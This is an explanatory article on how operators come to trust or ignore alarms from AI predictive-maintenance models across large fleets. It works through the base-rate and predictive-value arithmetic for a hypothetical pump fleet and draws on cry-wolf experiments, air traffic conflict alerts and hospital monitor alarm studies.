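# How operators come to trust or ignore AI alarms across large industrial fleets

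## How one model raises alarms for thousands of machines

Condition monitoring means measuring a running machine's vibration, temperature, pressure or electric current to find a fault before the machine breaks down. The older method sets a fixed limit for each sensor and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses it. Large operators now send readings from thousands of similar machines to one place, where software that has learned the pattern of normal running raises an alarm when a machine deviates from that pattern.

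The oil and gas company Shell is one of the larger users of AI predictive maintenance. In an interview for *How Shell Scaled AI Predictive Maintenance to Monitor 10,000 Pieces of Equipment* (Bhashyam, 2022), a Shell vice president said the programme monitored more than 10,000 machines, including pumps and compressors, and made over 15 million predictions a day. By June 2026 the programme covered more than 13,000 machines, according to C3 AI (2026), which supplies the software.

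A fleet is a large group of similar machines monitored by one model, and each machine is an asset. An alarm is any signal meant to make a person look or act; many authors call it an "alert". Only a few people receive a fleet's alarms, and they cannot walk over to the machine to check. Whether the model prevents any breakdowns depends on which alarms they act on. People who supervise large numbers of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands) now face a similar problem, but industry has dealt with it for much longer.

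### From sensor to site crew

Siemens's wind business, now Siemens Gamesa, has described most of how its models raise alarms for thousands of wind turbines. It runs a remote monitoring centre in Brande, Denmark, where analysts receive the fleet's alarms and pass some of them on to site crews. Merete Hoe, then head of the centre, described its work in about 2014 in *How big data can lead to lower wind power costs*, published in Modern Power Systems. At the time, the centre monitored close to 8,000 turbines with more than 100 diagnostic models.

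Hoe gives the simplified example of the hydraulic oil in a turbine. Under a fixed limit of 70°C, the turbine stops when the oil gets hotter than that, and a technician has to travel out to it. A diagnostic model instead calculates how warm the oil should be, given how hard the hydraulics are working and how well the cooling performs. If the oil stays warmer than expected, something may be wrong, even if the temperature is far below the limit. Engineers call the difference between the measured and expected values the residual.

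A machine with many sensors has many residuals, and the software has to turn them into one score. Alnegheimish, He and colleagues (2025), in *M2AD*, explain one way of doing this for equipment in Amazon's warehouses. A neural network learns from a period of normal running and predicts the next reading of every sensor. For each sensor k, the software compares the new error with the errors from the normal period and works out p_k, the probability of an error at least that extreme if nothing is wrong. It then combines the sensors:

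score = −2 × (w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … )

The w's are weights. An improbable error has a small p, so it adds a lot to the score. Several sensors with mildly improbable errors can together add as much as one sensor with a very improbable error. The model raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

Even when the predictions are good, a badly set threshold can make the alarms unreliable. The textbook rule for a sum of this kind treats the sensors as independent, but sensors on the same machine tend to move together, so the rule can make ordinary scores look alarming. Alnegheimish and colleagues tested this on public data from 28 servers at an internet company. They kept the prediction network and changed only the final step, replacing the textbook distribution with one fitted to scores from normal running. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that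 are correct with the share of faults found, rose from 0.26 to 0.91.

In Hoe's account, experts in Brande then reviewed more than 2,500 anomalies a week from the models and issued a little over 100 early warnings, or about one for every 25 anomalies. Site crews found 98% of the resulting work orders to be correct. The other 24 in 25 anomalies were not necessarily mistakes. Several may have concerned the same fault, and others may have been nuisance alarms, which are correct but call for no action. The 98% figure covers only what the experts passed on, so it excludes any real faults among the anomalies they set aside.

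The site crew makes the last check on an alarm. Siemens Gamesa's *Offshore service logistics*, a later and promotional account of the same centre, describes an operation with more than 130 experts and 10,000 turbines, each with about 300 sensors. It follows one alarm, in which a vibration analyst, Peter Nilaus Nielsen, notices an odd pattern from a turbine in the North Sea. A small team comes to suspect minor damage to the main bearing and tells the customer, the site managers and the service engineers at the same time. The bearing can run for another six months, but autumn storms would make a later trip difficult, so the team asks an engineer already due to cross the North Sea to look at it. The engineer can inspect the bearing, which Nielsen cannot see from Brande, but could not have detected the vibration pattern by standing in the turbine.

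Most such fleets use many models rather than one. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas, 2021) estimates about 10 models for the parts of each turbine, or 10,000 for a fleet of 1,000. Shell had over 10,000 models in service in 2022. Siemens Gamesa's *Remote Services for wind farms* describes 1.5 million individual digital models, which together flag around 250,000 deviations a year. Such a collection is one model for practical purposes because its members share a design, a supply of data and a way of setting thresholds, so they can all go wrong in the same way.

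### The four outcomes and the 5,000 pumps

When a model scores a machine, there are four possible outcomes. If the model raises an alarm, it is a true alarm when the machine has a fault and a false alarm when it doesn't. If the model raises no alarm, the result is a miss when the machine has a fault and a correct silence when it doesn't.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 5,000 pumps once a day, and 10 of them have a developing fault. The base rate, the share of assets with a fault at a given time, is 0.2%. The operator can choose between a loose threshold and a tight one.

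| | Loose threshold | Tight threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty pumps flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Share of healthy pumps flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| True alarms | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms | about 50 | about 5 |
| Misses | 1 | 3 |
| Correct silences | about 4,940 | about 4,985 |
| Predictive value | 15% | 58% |

The predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. With b for the base rate, h for the share of faulty machines that the model flags and f for the share of healthy machines that it flags, Bayes' theorem gives:

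predictive value = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

For the loose threshold, the predictive value is 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.00998), or 15%. About 50 of the model's 59 alarms are false, even though it catches nine faults in ten and wrongly flags only one healthy pump in a hundred. False alarms outnumber true ones because 1% of the 4,990 healthy pumps is far more than 90% of the 10 faulty ones. With the same model and threshold, the predictive value would be 65% if 100 of the 5,000 pumps had faults, and 99% if half of them did.

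Published figures suggest that 15% is realistic. Amazon's existing alarm system, which Alnegheimish and colleagues wanted to improve on, was right in 19.2% of its alarms at one site and 23.1% at another. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of informative alarms in the process industry below 20%. Analysts interviewed for the paper complained in particular of false alarms from faulty cables and sensors.

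*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* provides a check on the formula, using hospital patients instead of pumps. The model it evaluates watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospital stays. The model flagged 62% of those stays and 12.4% of the rest, so the formula gives a predictive value of just under 15%. The study reports 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one. The base rate was about 16 times that of the pumps, but the model was much more likely to flag patients without sepsis than the pump model was to flag healthy pumps, so the two differences roughly cancel.

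The tight threshold's 58% is harder to compare with practice, because the figure depends on which alarms count as correct. Amazon had no record of actual faults, so Alnegheimish and colleagues used repair orders instead. At the first site, 35% of their new model's alarms were correct if an alarm had to come between one and seven days before the order, and 60% were correct if any alarm within a seven-day window counted. The alarms matched only 17% of the orders under the stricter rule and 36% under the looser one. Some of those repairs may have had no warning signs that a sensor could detect. Even so, the pump example probably understates how many faults the model would miss.

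The negative predictive value is the share of machines without an alarm that are in fact healthy. For the pumps, it is 99.98% at the loose threshold and 99.94% at the tight one. These figures are high mostly because few pumps are faulty. Even with the model switched off, 99.8% of the pumps without an alarm would be healthy, since that is the share of healthy pumps in the whole fleet.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, uses a distinction between compliance and reliance from Meyer's earlier work. Compliance is acting as if there is a fault when an alarm sounds, and reliance is acting as if all is well when no alarm sounds. For an ideally rational operator, compliance should depend only on the predictive value of alarms, which is how often they are true, and reliance only on the predictive value of silence. Real operators follow this pattern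 less closely, and a low predictive value tends to make them slower to respond or less willing to respond at all.

### What a larger fleet changes

Suppose the operator doubles the fleet to 10,000 pumps, of which 20 have faults. At the loose threshold, the model now raises 18 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The predictive value is still 15%, because it depends only on rates and not on the number of machines. But the total number of alarms rises from 59 a day to about 118, so if the company hires nobody, each analyst has twice as many to review. The number of missed faults also doubles, from one to two.

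A fleet model lets machines with years of data help to monitor new machines that have hardly any, but only if the new machines resemble the old ones. *TARD (2025)*, a paper on fault detection under changing conditions, points out that most such methods assume the machines behave alike. Often they do not. In *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment (2026)*, a common model for a group of refrigerators detected five failures out of six on some units and two out of six on another. Adapting the model to each unit cut the missed failures from 23 to 5 and also reduced the false alarms. The counts per refrigerator are small, but the gap between units matters because a fleet-wide detection rate of 90% could hide a group of pumps with half that rate. An analyst who saw only the average would be far too confident that those pumps were healthy when no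 alarm was raised.

### Errors that the whole fleet shares

If each pump's false alarms were independent of the others', the daily total would be fairly steady, and a company could plan its staffing around it. With 4,990 healthy pumps, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the average would be about 50 and the standard deviation about 7. The total would fall between 36 and 64 on about 19 days in 20.

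But the pumps share a model, and often the same make of sensor and the same software. Suppose an update to the sensors reaches 1,000 of the pumps and shifts their readings enough for the model to flag 30% of the healthy ones. Those pumps now produce about 300 false alarms, and the rest of the fleet produces its usual 40. The nine true alarms are now in a list of nearly 350, so the predictive value has dropped below 3%.

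Concept drift is an unforeseen change in the behaviour of the data. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift (2024)* describes how it can cause false alarms in a system that monitors motor temperatures. The model keeps predicting from the old pattern, so the gap between predicted and measured temperatures grows even though the motor is sound. Martinez and colleagues list sensor recalibration and part replacement among the causes in wind turbines. Wear also changes the data, and the model is meant to detect wear, so the software cannot disregard every change. Automatic drift detectors do not yet solve this problem. Four experts marked the periods of drift in three years of data from 98 turbines. The ten detectors tested found between 32% and 82% of those periods, and only 26% to 57% of the detectors' signals were correct.

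In cars, alarms go straight to the driver, with no analyst in between. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes a software release on October 23, 2021 that disrupted communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode. This could cause false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking. The fault potentially affected 11,728 cars, and complaints began the next morning. Tesla linked 39 customer reports to the problem and knew of no crashes. Within hours, it began restoring older software on some affected cars and switching off the warnings and automatic braking on others, which left those cars without alarms for a day or so. It began releasing a corrected version on October 25.

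A fleet's surroundings can also change while its software stays the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alarms from one widely used sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while daily alarms rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alarms after its nurses reported too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Many of the extra alarms may have been true, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but true alarms added to the nurses' workload as much as false ones did.

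A shared error can also remove alarms, which is harder to notice because nobody calls to complain, as nurses and drivers do when there are too many. Continuous retraining on recent data is a common response to drift, but Martinez and colleagues advise against it for fault detection because the model also learns from the faults and begins to classify them as normal. A model retrained this way can stop raising alarms for worn bearings.

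### Ignored alarms and trusted silence

Human oversight of a fleet can fail in two ways. In the first, the model raises a true alarm and nobody acts on it. A frequent cause is alarm fatigue, in which people exposed to many alarms respond to them less. An analyst who has opened 50 false alarms since the morning is clearly at risk. In the second, the model misses a fault and people take the absence of an alarm as proof that the machine is sound. This is a form of automation bias, which means relying on an automated system's advice or lack of warning instead of checking for oneself.

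With the loose threshold, the first failure puts nine faulty pumps at risk and the second puts one at risk. The tight threshold spares the analysts 45 false alarms a day, but it misses three faulty pumps that only someone who still checks independently will find.

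## Predicting how operators will respond to false alarms

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after experiencing false ones. At the loose threshold, about 50 of the 59 alarms that reach the pump analysts each day are false, so some cry-wolf effect seems likely. It could range from analysts taking an extra minute over each alarm to no longer opening them. Psychologists have mostly studied the effect with students in simulated control rooms and cockpits. Based on their results, the predictive value of the alarms is a reasonable first guide to how people will respond, though what people can check for themselves and how busy they are can matter even more.

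### What a rational operator would do

Joachim Meyer, whose distinction between compliance and reliance the previous section introduced, treats the response to an alarm as a decision under uncertainty. Let p be the predictive value of the alarms, F the cost of responding to a false alarm and M the extra cost of ignoring a true one. Responding wastes (1 − p) × F on average, and ignoring the alarm costs p × M. A rational operator therefore responds when

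p × M > (1 − p) × F

At the loose threshold, p is 15%, so it is worth responding if ignoring a fault costs more than about 5.5 times as much as a needless response, which is easily true for a large pump. At the tight threshold, p is 58%, so responding is worthwhile even if the two mistakes cost the same.

The same reasoning applies to pumps with no alarm. At the loose threshold, about one in 4,940 of these pumps has a fault, so checking one independently is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs nearly 5,000 times as much as the check.

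Two predictions follow. The first is that an operator with only the alarm to go on should respond to every alarm from the same stream or none, because they all have the same p. The second is that false alarms should affect only compliance, and misses only reliance. Experiments have contradicted the first prediction and given mixed results on the second.

### Whether false alarms also weaken trust in silence

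*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether compliance and reliance are separate, using 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group of eight had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely, but it missed 32 of the 40 faults.

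The effect of misses was consistent with Meyer's argument. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to its true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). But they followed the target less accurately while the alarm was silent, because they were also watching the gauge.

False alarms hurt students' performance both when the alarm sounded and when it was silent. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, about four times as long as those with the perfect one. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so most of the loss was time spent double-checking. While the alarm was silent, they also followed the target significantly worse than the perfect-alarm group, apparently because they kept watching the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a fault and they had no need to check.

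One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people who hear many of them come to see the whole system as unreliable. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar effect when they made both kinds of error equally visible. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red or green cue, and received feedback after every image. In both groups, 90% of the green cues were correct. Students also relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct, but when only 75% of the red cues were correct, the green cues had no measurable influence on their answers. Making the green cues less accurate did not change how students responded to the red ones.

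Alternatively, people may fear missing something more than they fear responding needlessly, so any doubt about a system makes them distrust it even when it raises no alarm. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification*, Wiczorek and Meyer gave 72 students a similar image task. Students lost 2 points for taking a second look and 10 for a wrong answer. Half believed they were screening for cancer, and half believed they were sorting two types of tissue. When the system was prone to false alarms, the cancer group often took a second look after both kinds of cue. The tissue group did so much less, although its system had the same error rates. The results for the other systems only partly matched the predictions, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

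Other experiments favour Meyer. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a tracking task, which stood in for flying, while watching for other aircraft. Among 80 aircraft, a neutral alarm threshold produced 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and a looser one produced 16 false alarms and 4 misses. With the looser threshold, the pilots complied less with the alarms but did better on the tracking task. Because the looser threshold produced fewer misses, the share of silences that were correct rose from 71% to 82%. The pilots therefore had more reason to rely on silence, and their better tracking suggests that they did.

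In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found no sign that false alarms made people rely less on the system's silence. When nine alarms in ten were false but silence was correct 98% of the time, students who could check the silent cases hardly ever did.

The last result is probably the best guide to a fleet. In all three experiments where false alarms weakened reliance, half of the trials contained a fault, and people who expect a fault half the time have good reason to keep watching for one. But only one pump in 500 has a fault, so an analyst who is tired of false alarms is unlikely to start inspecting the thousands of silent pumps, and is more likely to make the mistake of trusting those pumps too much.

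### Responding to a share of the alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Only about 10% of the students responded to all or none of the alarms, as the rational rule requires. The other 90% or so responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, found that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

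Matching is a poor compromise when operators choose at random which alarms to respond to. If a share p of alarms are true and an operator responds to a random share p of them, the operator is right about p² + (1 − p)² of the time. With p at 15%, that is 74.5%, while ignoring every alarm would be right 85% of the time. If a missed fault is much worse than a needless response, responding to every alarm is better than either. Matching helps only if the operator has information beyond the alarm itself that helps identify the true ones.

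Response speed also depends on predictive value, and may drop abruptly as predictive value falls. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, as Manzey and colleagues summarise it, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but clearly slowed down at 25%, the lowest value tested. At least for that task, the drop therefore lies between 25% and 39%, which is above the 15% in the pump example.

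Manzey and colleagues looked more closely at how individuals respond. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of containers. The students could not verify the alarms. In every group, the system caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The groups differed only in the share of containers that were bad, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students learned these figures from practice and from a table. They lost as much for a wrong decision of either kind as they gained for a right one.

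On average, the results looked like probability matching when half the alarms or fewer were true. At a predictive value of 10%, for example, the students ended up responding to about 16% of alarms. But individual students mostly followed one of two very different strategies. Of the 35 students in the three groups with the least accurate alarms, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, including seven of the 12 students at a predictive value of 10% and four of the 12 at 50%. Another 16 responded to only some alarms, though usually to a larger share than were true. The remaining three responded to practically all of them.

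In the 70% and 90% groups, by contrast, 16 of the 21 students responded to nearly every alarm, and none ignored the alarms altogether.

Ignoring the alarms was the best strategy whenever fewer than half were true, because the penalties were equal and the students could not tell a true alarm from a false one. It also left more time for the sums. The students who responded to some alarms scored worse. A company whose analysts ignore alarms should therefore ask whether its targets and staffing make this the sensible choice.

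### When people can check an alarm

In the second experiment, 80 other students could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was bad. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do sums. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check mostly when about half the alarms were true, and to keep ignoring alarms that were nearly always false.

The students checked almost all of the least accurate alarms instead. Of the 32 students whose alarms had a predictive value of 10% or 30%, only two ignored more than half of them by the second block of trials, and none ignored 90%, so the cry-wolf effect had practically disappeared. Students with the least accurate alarms even made the best decisions about them. At a predictive value of 10%, 98% of decisions were correct, compared with 82% at 70%, because students who mostly trusted their alarms often skipped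 the check.

This checking took time. In the groups where no more than half the alarms were true, the students completed nearly a fifth fewer orders than the corresponding groups in the first experiment.

A third experiment, with 60 students, nearly doubled the time it took to check an alarm, to about 14 seconds. The students checked slightly less often, but only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

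Adding other work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. They were more likely than students in the second experiment to ignore poor alarms and to accept good ones without checking. At a predictive value of 10%, they ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. At 30%, checking was still the most common response. At 70%, they complied with most alarms without checking. When silence was correct 93% of the time, they checked about 9% of silent cases, compared with about 40% in the second experiment.

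These experiments probably make checking look more effective than it is in industry. The image the students checked always showed whether an alarm was right, whereas a vibration trend may leave an analyst unsure. The students could act on an alarm with one click, while sending a crew to a pump can take a day. But missing a bad container was no worse for the students than a false alarm, so analysts who know that a missed fault could wreck a pump may be less willing to ignore alarms than the students in the first experiment were.

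### The 70% rule and its limits

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments is the usual source for a reliability cut-off below which an automated aid is worse than none. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) cites Wickens and Dixon's work for a cut-off of 70%. Wickens and Colcombe put it at around 75%. Neither figure is a sharp boundary, and a fleet operator has other reasons not to treat either as one.

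Reliability here means the share of the system's indications, including silences, that are correct. The pump model is 99% reliable at the loose threshold, even though its predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true, is only 15%. Switching the model off would raise its reliability to 99.8%. An operator can learn very little from reliability when faults are rare. In the laboratory, where faults often occur in half the trials, the two measures tend to be much closer. Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone system had a reliability of 60% and a predictive value of 56%.

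The type of error also matters. Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone system had the same 60% reliability, but students who used it detected faults about as well as students with no alarm. Students with the false-alarm-prone system did worse and took more than twice as long.

The "worse than none" comparison also applies only where a person could do the job unaided, as the students could by reading their gauge. Nobody can watch 5,000 pumps, so a model whose alarms are mostly false may still be far better than no model.

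A company also can't count on people to abandon an aid that has become useless. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better without it. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, people partly adjusted to the warnings' accuracy but kept responding to useless ones until the end.

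### Why air traffic controllers did not cry wolf

The best evidence against a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms lead operators to distrust true ones, comes from working air traffic controllers. A conflict alert warns them that two aircraft are about to come too close to each other. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and judged 47% of them false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts were no slower to respond to true alerts and no more likely to leave them unanswered, and their aircraft did not come too close more often.

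In the journal version of the study, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), false alerts ranged from 28% at one centre to 58% at another. Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, so controllers seem to have been ignoring the false ones.

The controllers could do this because they did not depend on the alert to know where the aircraft were. They could see both aircraft on a radar display, talked to the pilots by radio and had often planned the flight paths themselves. Allendoerfer and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared voice recordings with the times of 607 conflict alerts. When controllers acted on an aircraft involved in an alert, they did so before the alert in 67% of cases.

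Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, and none of those cases led to an official separation error. About half of the aircraft involved were on military, training or other special flights, often with paths agreed in advance. Nearly a third of the en route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for any response to have ended them.

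When a controller took no action until after the alert had sounded and then warned a pilot about nearby traffic, the warning typically came more than a minute after the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues suspect that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, so a slow response was not necessarily a sign of distrust. To show a cry-wolf effect, a fleet operator therefore has to count the true alarms that people ignored or answered late, rather than all alarms that went unopened or were answered late.

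These studies do not rule out a rare but serious failure. The aviation agency had asked for its study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to an alert. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to a separation error, so the data contained no such incident to examine, but the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 500. Allendoerfer and colleagues still warned that the many nuisance alerts could make controllers less sensitive to real ones, although they based this on research in other fields.

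The pump analysts can look at trends and maintenance records, but unlike the controllers, they rarely know about a fault before the model flags it. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers complied less with alerts and relied more on the absence of an alert to mean there was no conflict. If that holds outside aviation, analysts will respond worst to faults that barely show in the data they can read themselves.

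### Whether distrust spreads from one pump to another

In most of these experiments, each person dealt with a single alarm system. A pump analyst sees alarms from thousands of machines, and a few pumps with bad sensors may produce most of the false ones. Analysts could learn to distrust only the alarms from those pumps, or they could come to distrust alarms from every machine.

In *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, David Keller and Stephen Rice tested whether people judge each automated aid by its own record (component-specific trust) or treat all the aids alike based on their combined record (system-wide trust). Participants in a simulated flight task monitored several gauges, some with a perfect aid and some with an unreliable one. They treated the perfect aid much as they treated the unreliable ones, which supports system-wide trust. Geels-Blair, Rice and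 Schwark later reported that both false alarms and misses could spread distrust from one aid to others in a simulated aviation task.

Participants in short experiments have little time to learn how reliable each gauge is, and people with years on the job may be better at judging which ones to trust. Allendoerfer and colleagues recorded a pilot asking why the published approach to an airport set off low-altitude alerts. The controller explained that the alerts relied on a map of safe altitudes with wrong values, and added, "I don't know if or when they'll ever fix it." This is only one conversation, but it shows how operators who know the cause of certain false alarms can limit their distrust to those alarms.

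When one pump gives false alarms, operators have some reason to distrust alarms from others in the fleet, because pumps with the same sensor software are likely to share the same false alarms. In the earlier example, a sensor update to 1,000 of the pumps raised the daily total to nearly 350 alarms, of which fewer than 3% were true. But the rate differed widely within the fleet. About 2 in 300 alarms were true among the updated pumps, compared with about 7 in 47 among the other 4,000, which is the same 15% as before the update.

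An analyst who knows about the update can handle the 300 separately and keep responding to the 47 as usual. An analyst who sees one long list will probably treat every alarm as having a 3% chance of being true. Seven of the nine faulty pumps that the model caught would then get less attention because of a problem that does not affect them. Labelling each alarm with the pump's sensor type and software version should help, though the experiments did not test this.

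### A forecast for the 5,000 pumps

The company can make a rough forecast by comparing the predictive value of its alarms with the nearest groups in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. At the loose threshold, the predictive value of 15% lies between their 10% and 30% groups. If the analysts cannot check alarms, about half of them will probably ignore nearly all alarms, and the average response rate might be around 20%. At the tight threshold, the predictive value of 58% lies between the group that responded to about half of its alarms and the one that responded to almost all, so two thirds is a plausible guess for the response rate.

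| | Loose threshold | Tight threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms per day | 9 | 7 |
| Acted on if analysts cannot check | about 2 | about 5 |
| Acted on if analysts check every alarm | 9 | 7 |

Without checking, the tight threshold leads to more repairs, even though the model detects fewer faults with it. The loose threshold is better when checking is reliable, so the company cannot choose between them on the model's accuracy alone.

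The bottom row assumes that a check always gives the right answer and that analysts have time for it. If each check takes ten minutes, 59 alarms a day need almost ten hours of work. The fourth experiment suggests that when other duties leave less time for checks, responses will move back towards the middle row. Some analysts may still check every alarm while others stop checking.

Such differences between analysts matter because a developing fault often sets off alarms on several days, giving people more than one chance to respond. Suppose the model flags a faulty pump every day for a week. If each alarm has an independent 20% chance of a response, the chance of at least one response that week is 79%. Now suppose that half the analysts respond to 40% of alarms and the other half to none, and that each pump always goes to the same analyst. The average response rate is still 20%, but the chance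 of a response within the week falls to 49%, because half the faulty pumps go to analysts who never respond. Sending repeat alarms to a different analyst would recover much of the difference without changing the model.

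## Checking the prediction against hospital wards

The forecast for the 5,000 pumps is based mostly on studies of students in simulators. It can be checked against hospital wards, where researchers have filmed trained nurses responding to alarms about real patients. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen level. It sounds an alarm when a reading leaves its set range or the software detects an abnormal heart rhythm.

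Nurses answer many of these alarms late or not at all, for which there are three plausible explanations. There may be more alarms than anyone could answer, in which case reducing the number should help even if the share of true alarms stays the same. Too many alarms may be false, in which case nurses should respond better as the share of true alarms rises. Or nurses may be using what they know about each patient to pick out the alarms that matter, in which case they should answer the important ones quickly, and a slow average response time is less worrying.

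### Alarm counts in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes from those patients alone.

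Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms with the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. The alarms therefore had a predictive value of about 11%, a little below the pump model's 15% at the loose threshold. Some false alarms had a lasting cause in one patient, such as a pacemaker that changed the shape of the heartbeat on the recording. Even true alarms often needed no action. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

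Drew and colleagues describe a death, widely reported in 2010, that federal investigators blamed on alarm fatigue. Several alarms for a low heart rate sounded before the patient's cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. The paper did not measure how nurses responded to alarms, and one case can't establish how common this is. Alarm counts alone also don't explain why it happens.

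### Filming the nurses

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, using up to six cameras in a room. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led to, or should have led to, treatment or a bedside consultation. They classed all other alarms, including false alarms and nuisance alarms, as non-actionable. When a potentially critical alarm sounded in a room with no clinician, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in.

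Response times were longer when the same patient had set off more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. The table gives the statistical model's estimates.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the general ward, the increase in the top group came from a minority of very slow responses. Nurses answered half of that group's alarms within 8.3 minutes, no slower than in the lowest group. But a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the lowest group.

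This fits all three explanations, although it looks like alarm fatigue. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were correct but only 13% were actionable, so most were correct but required no action. In the laboratory, the cry-wolf effect came from alarms that were wrong. If a child has just set off 80 alarms that needed no action, the next one probably needs none either, so a nurse who takes longer to respond may be reasoning well. The nurse may also be busier, and Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was.

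Their next study was large enough to adjust for such factors, and the effect of recent non-actionable alarms disappeared. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), it covered 38 nurses and 100 patients, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms. Only 50 of those were actionable. Several other things did affect how long nurses took to respond:

| | Faster | Slower |
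|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | 1.2 minutes (potentially lethal heart rhythm) | 10.4 minutes (other) |
| Patients per nurse | 3.5 minutes (one) | 10.6 minutes (more than two) |
| Nurse's experience | 4.4 minutes (under a year) | 8.8 minutes (a year or more) |
| Earlier alarm had needed action | 5.5 minutes (yes) | 10.7 minutes (no) |
| Family in the room | 6.3 minutes (no) | 11.7 minutes (yes) |

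Most of these differences make sense if nurses are estimating how likely a child is to be in danger. A parent in the room can call for help, and a child who has needed treatment once may need it again. The number of patients per nurse points to workload instead. The effect of experience is ambiguous, because over the years nurses may learn which alarms are harmless or simply get used to ignoring them.

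The best evidence that the nurses were choosing well is that they answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* Only 0.4% of alarms were actionable, so someone relying on the alarm alone should respond only if ignoring an actionable alarm is more than 200 times as bad as making a needless trip. The nurses evidently had information beyond the alarm itself. But the average covers at most 50 actionable alarms, too few to show how often a nurse might miss one.

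Nurses also became slightly slower to respond to alarms with each hour of a shift. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* attributes this to chronic alarm fatigue, but ordinary tiredness would produce the same pattern.

### How nurses choose which alarms to answer

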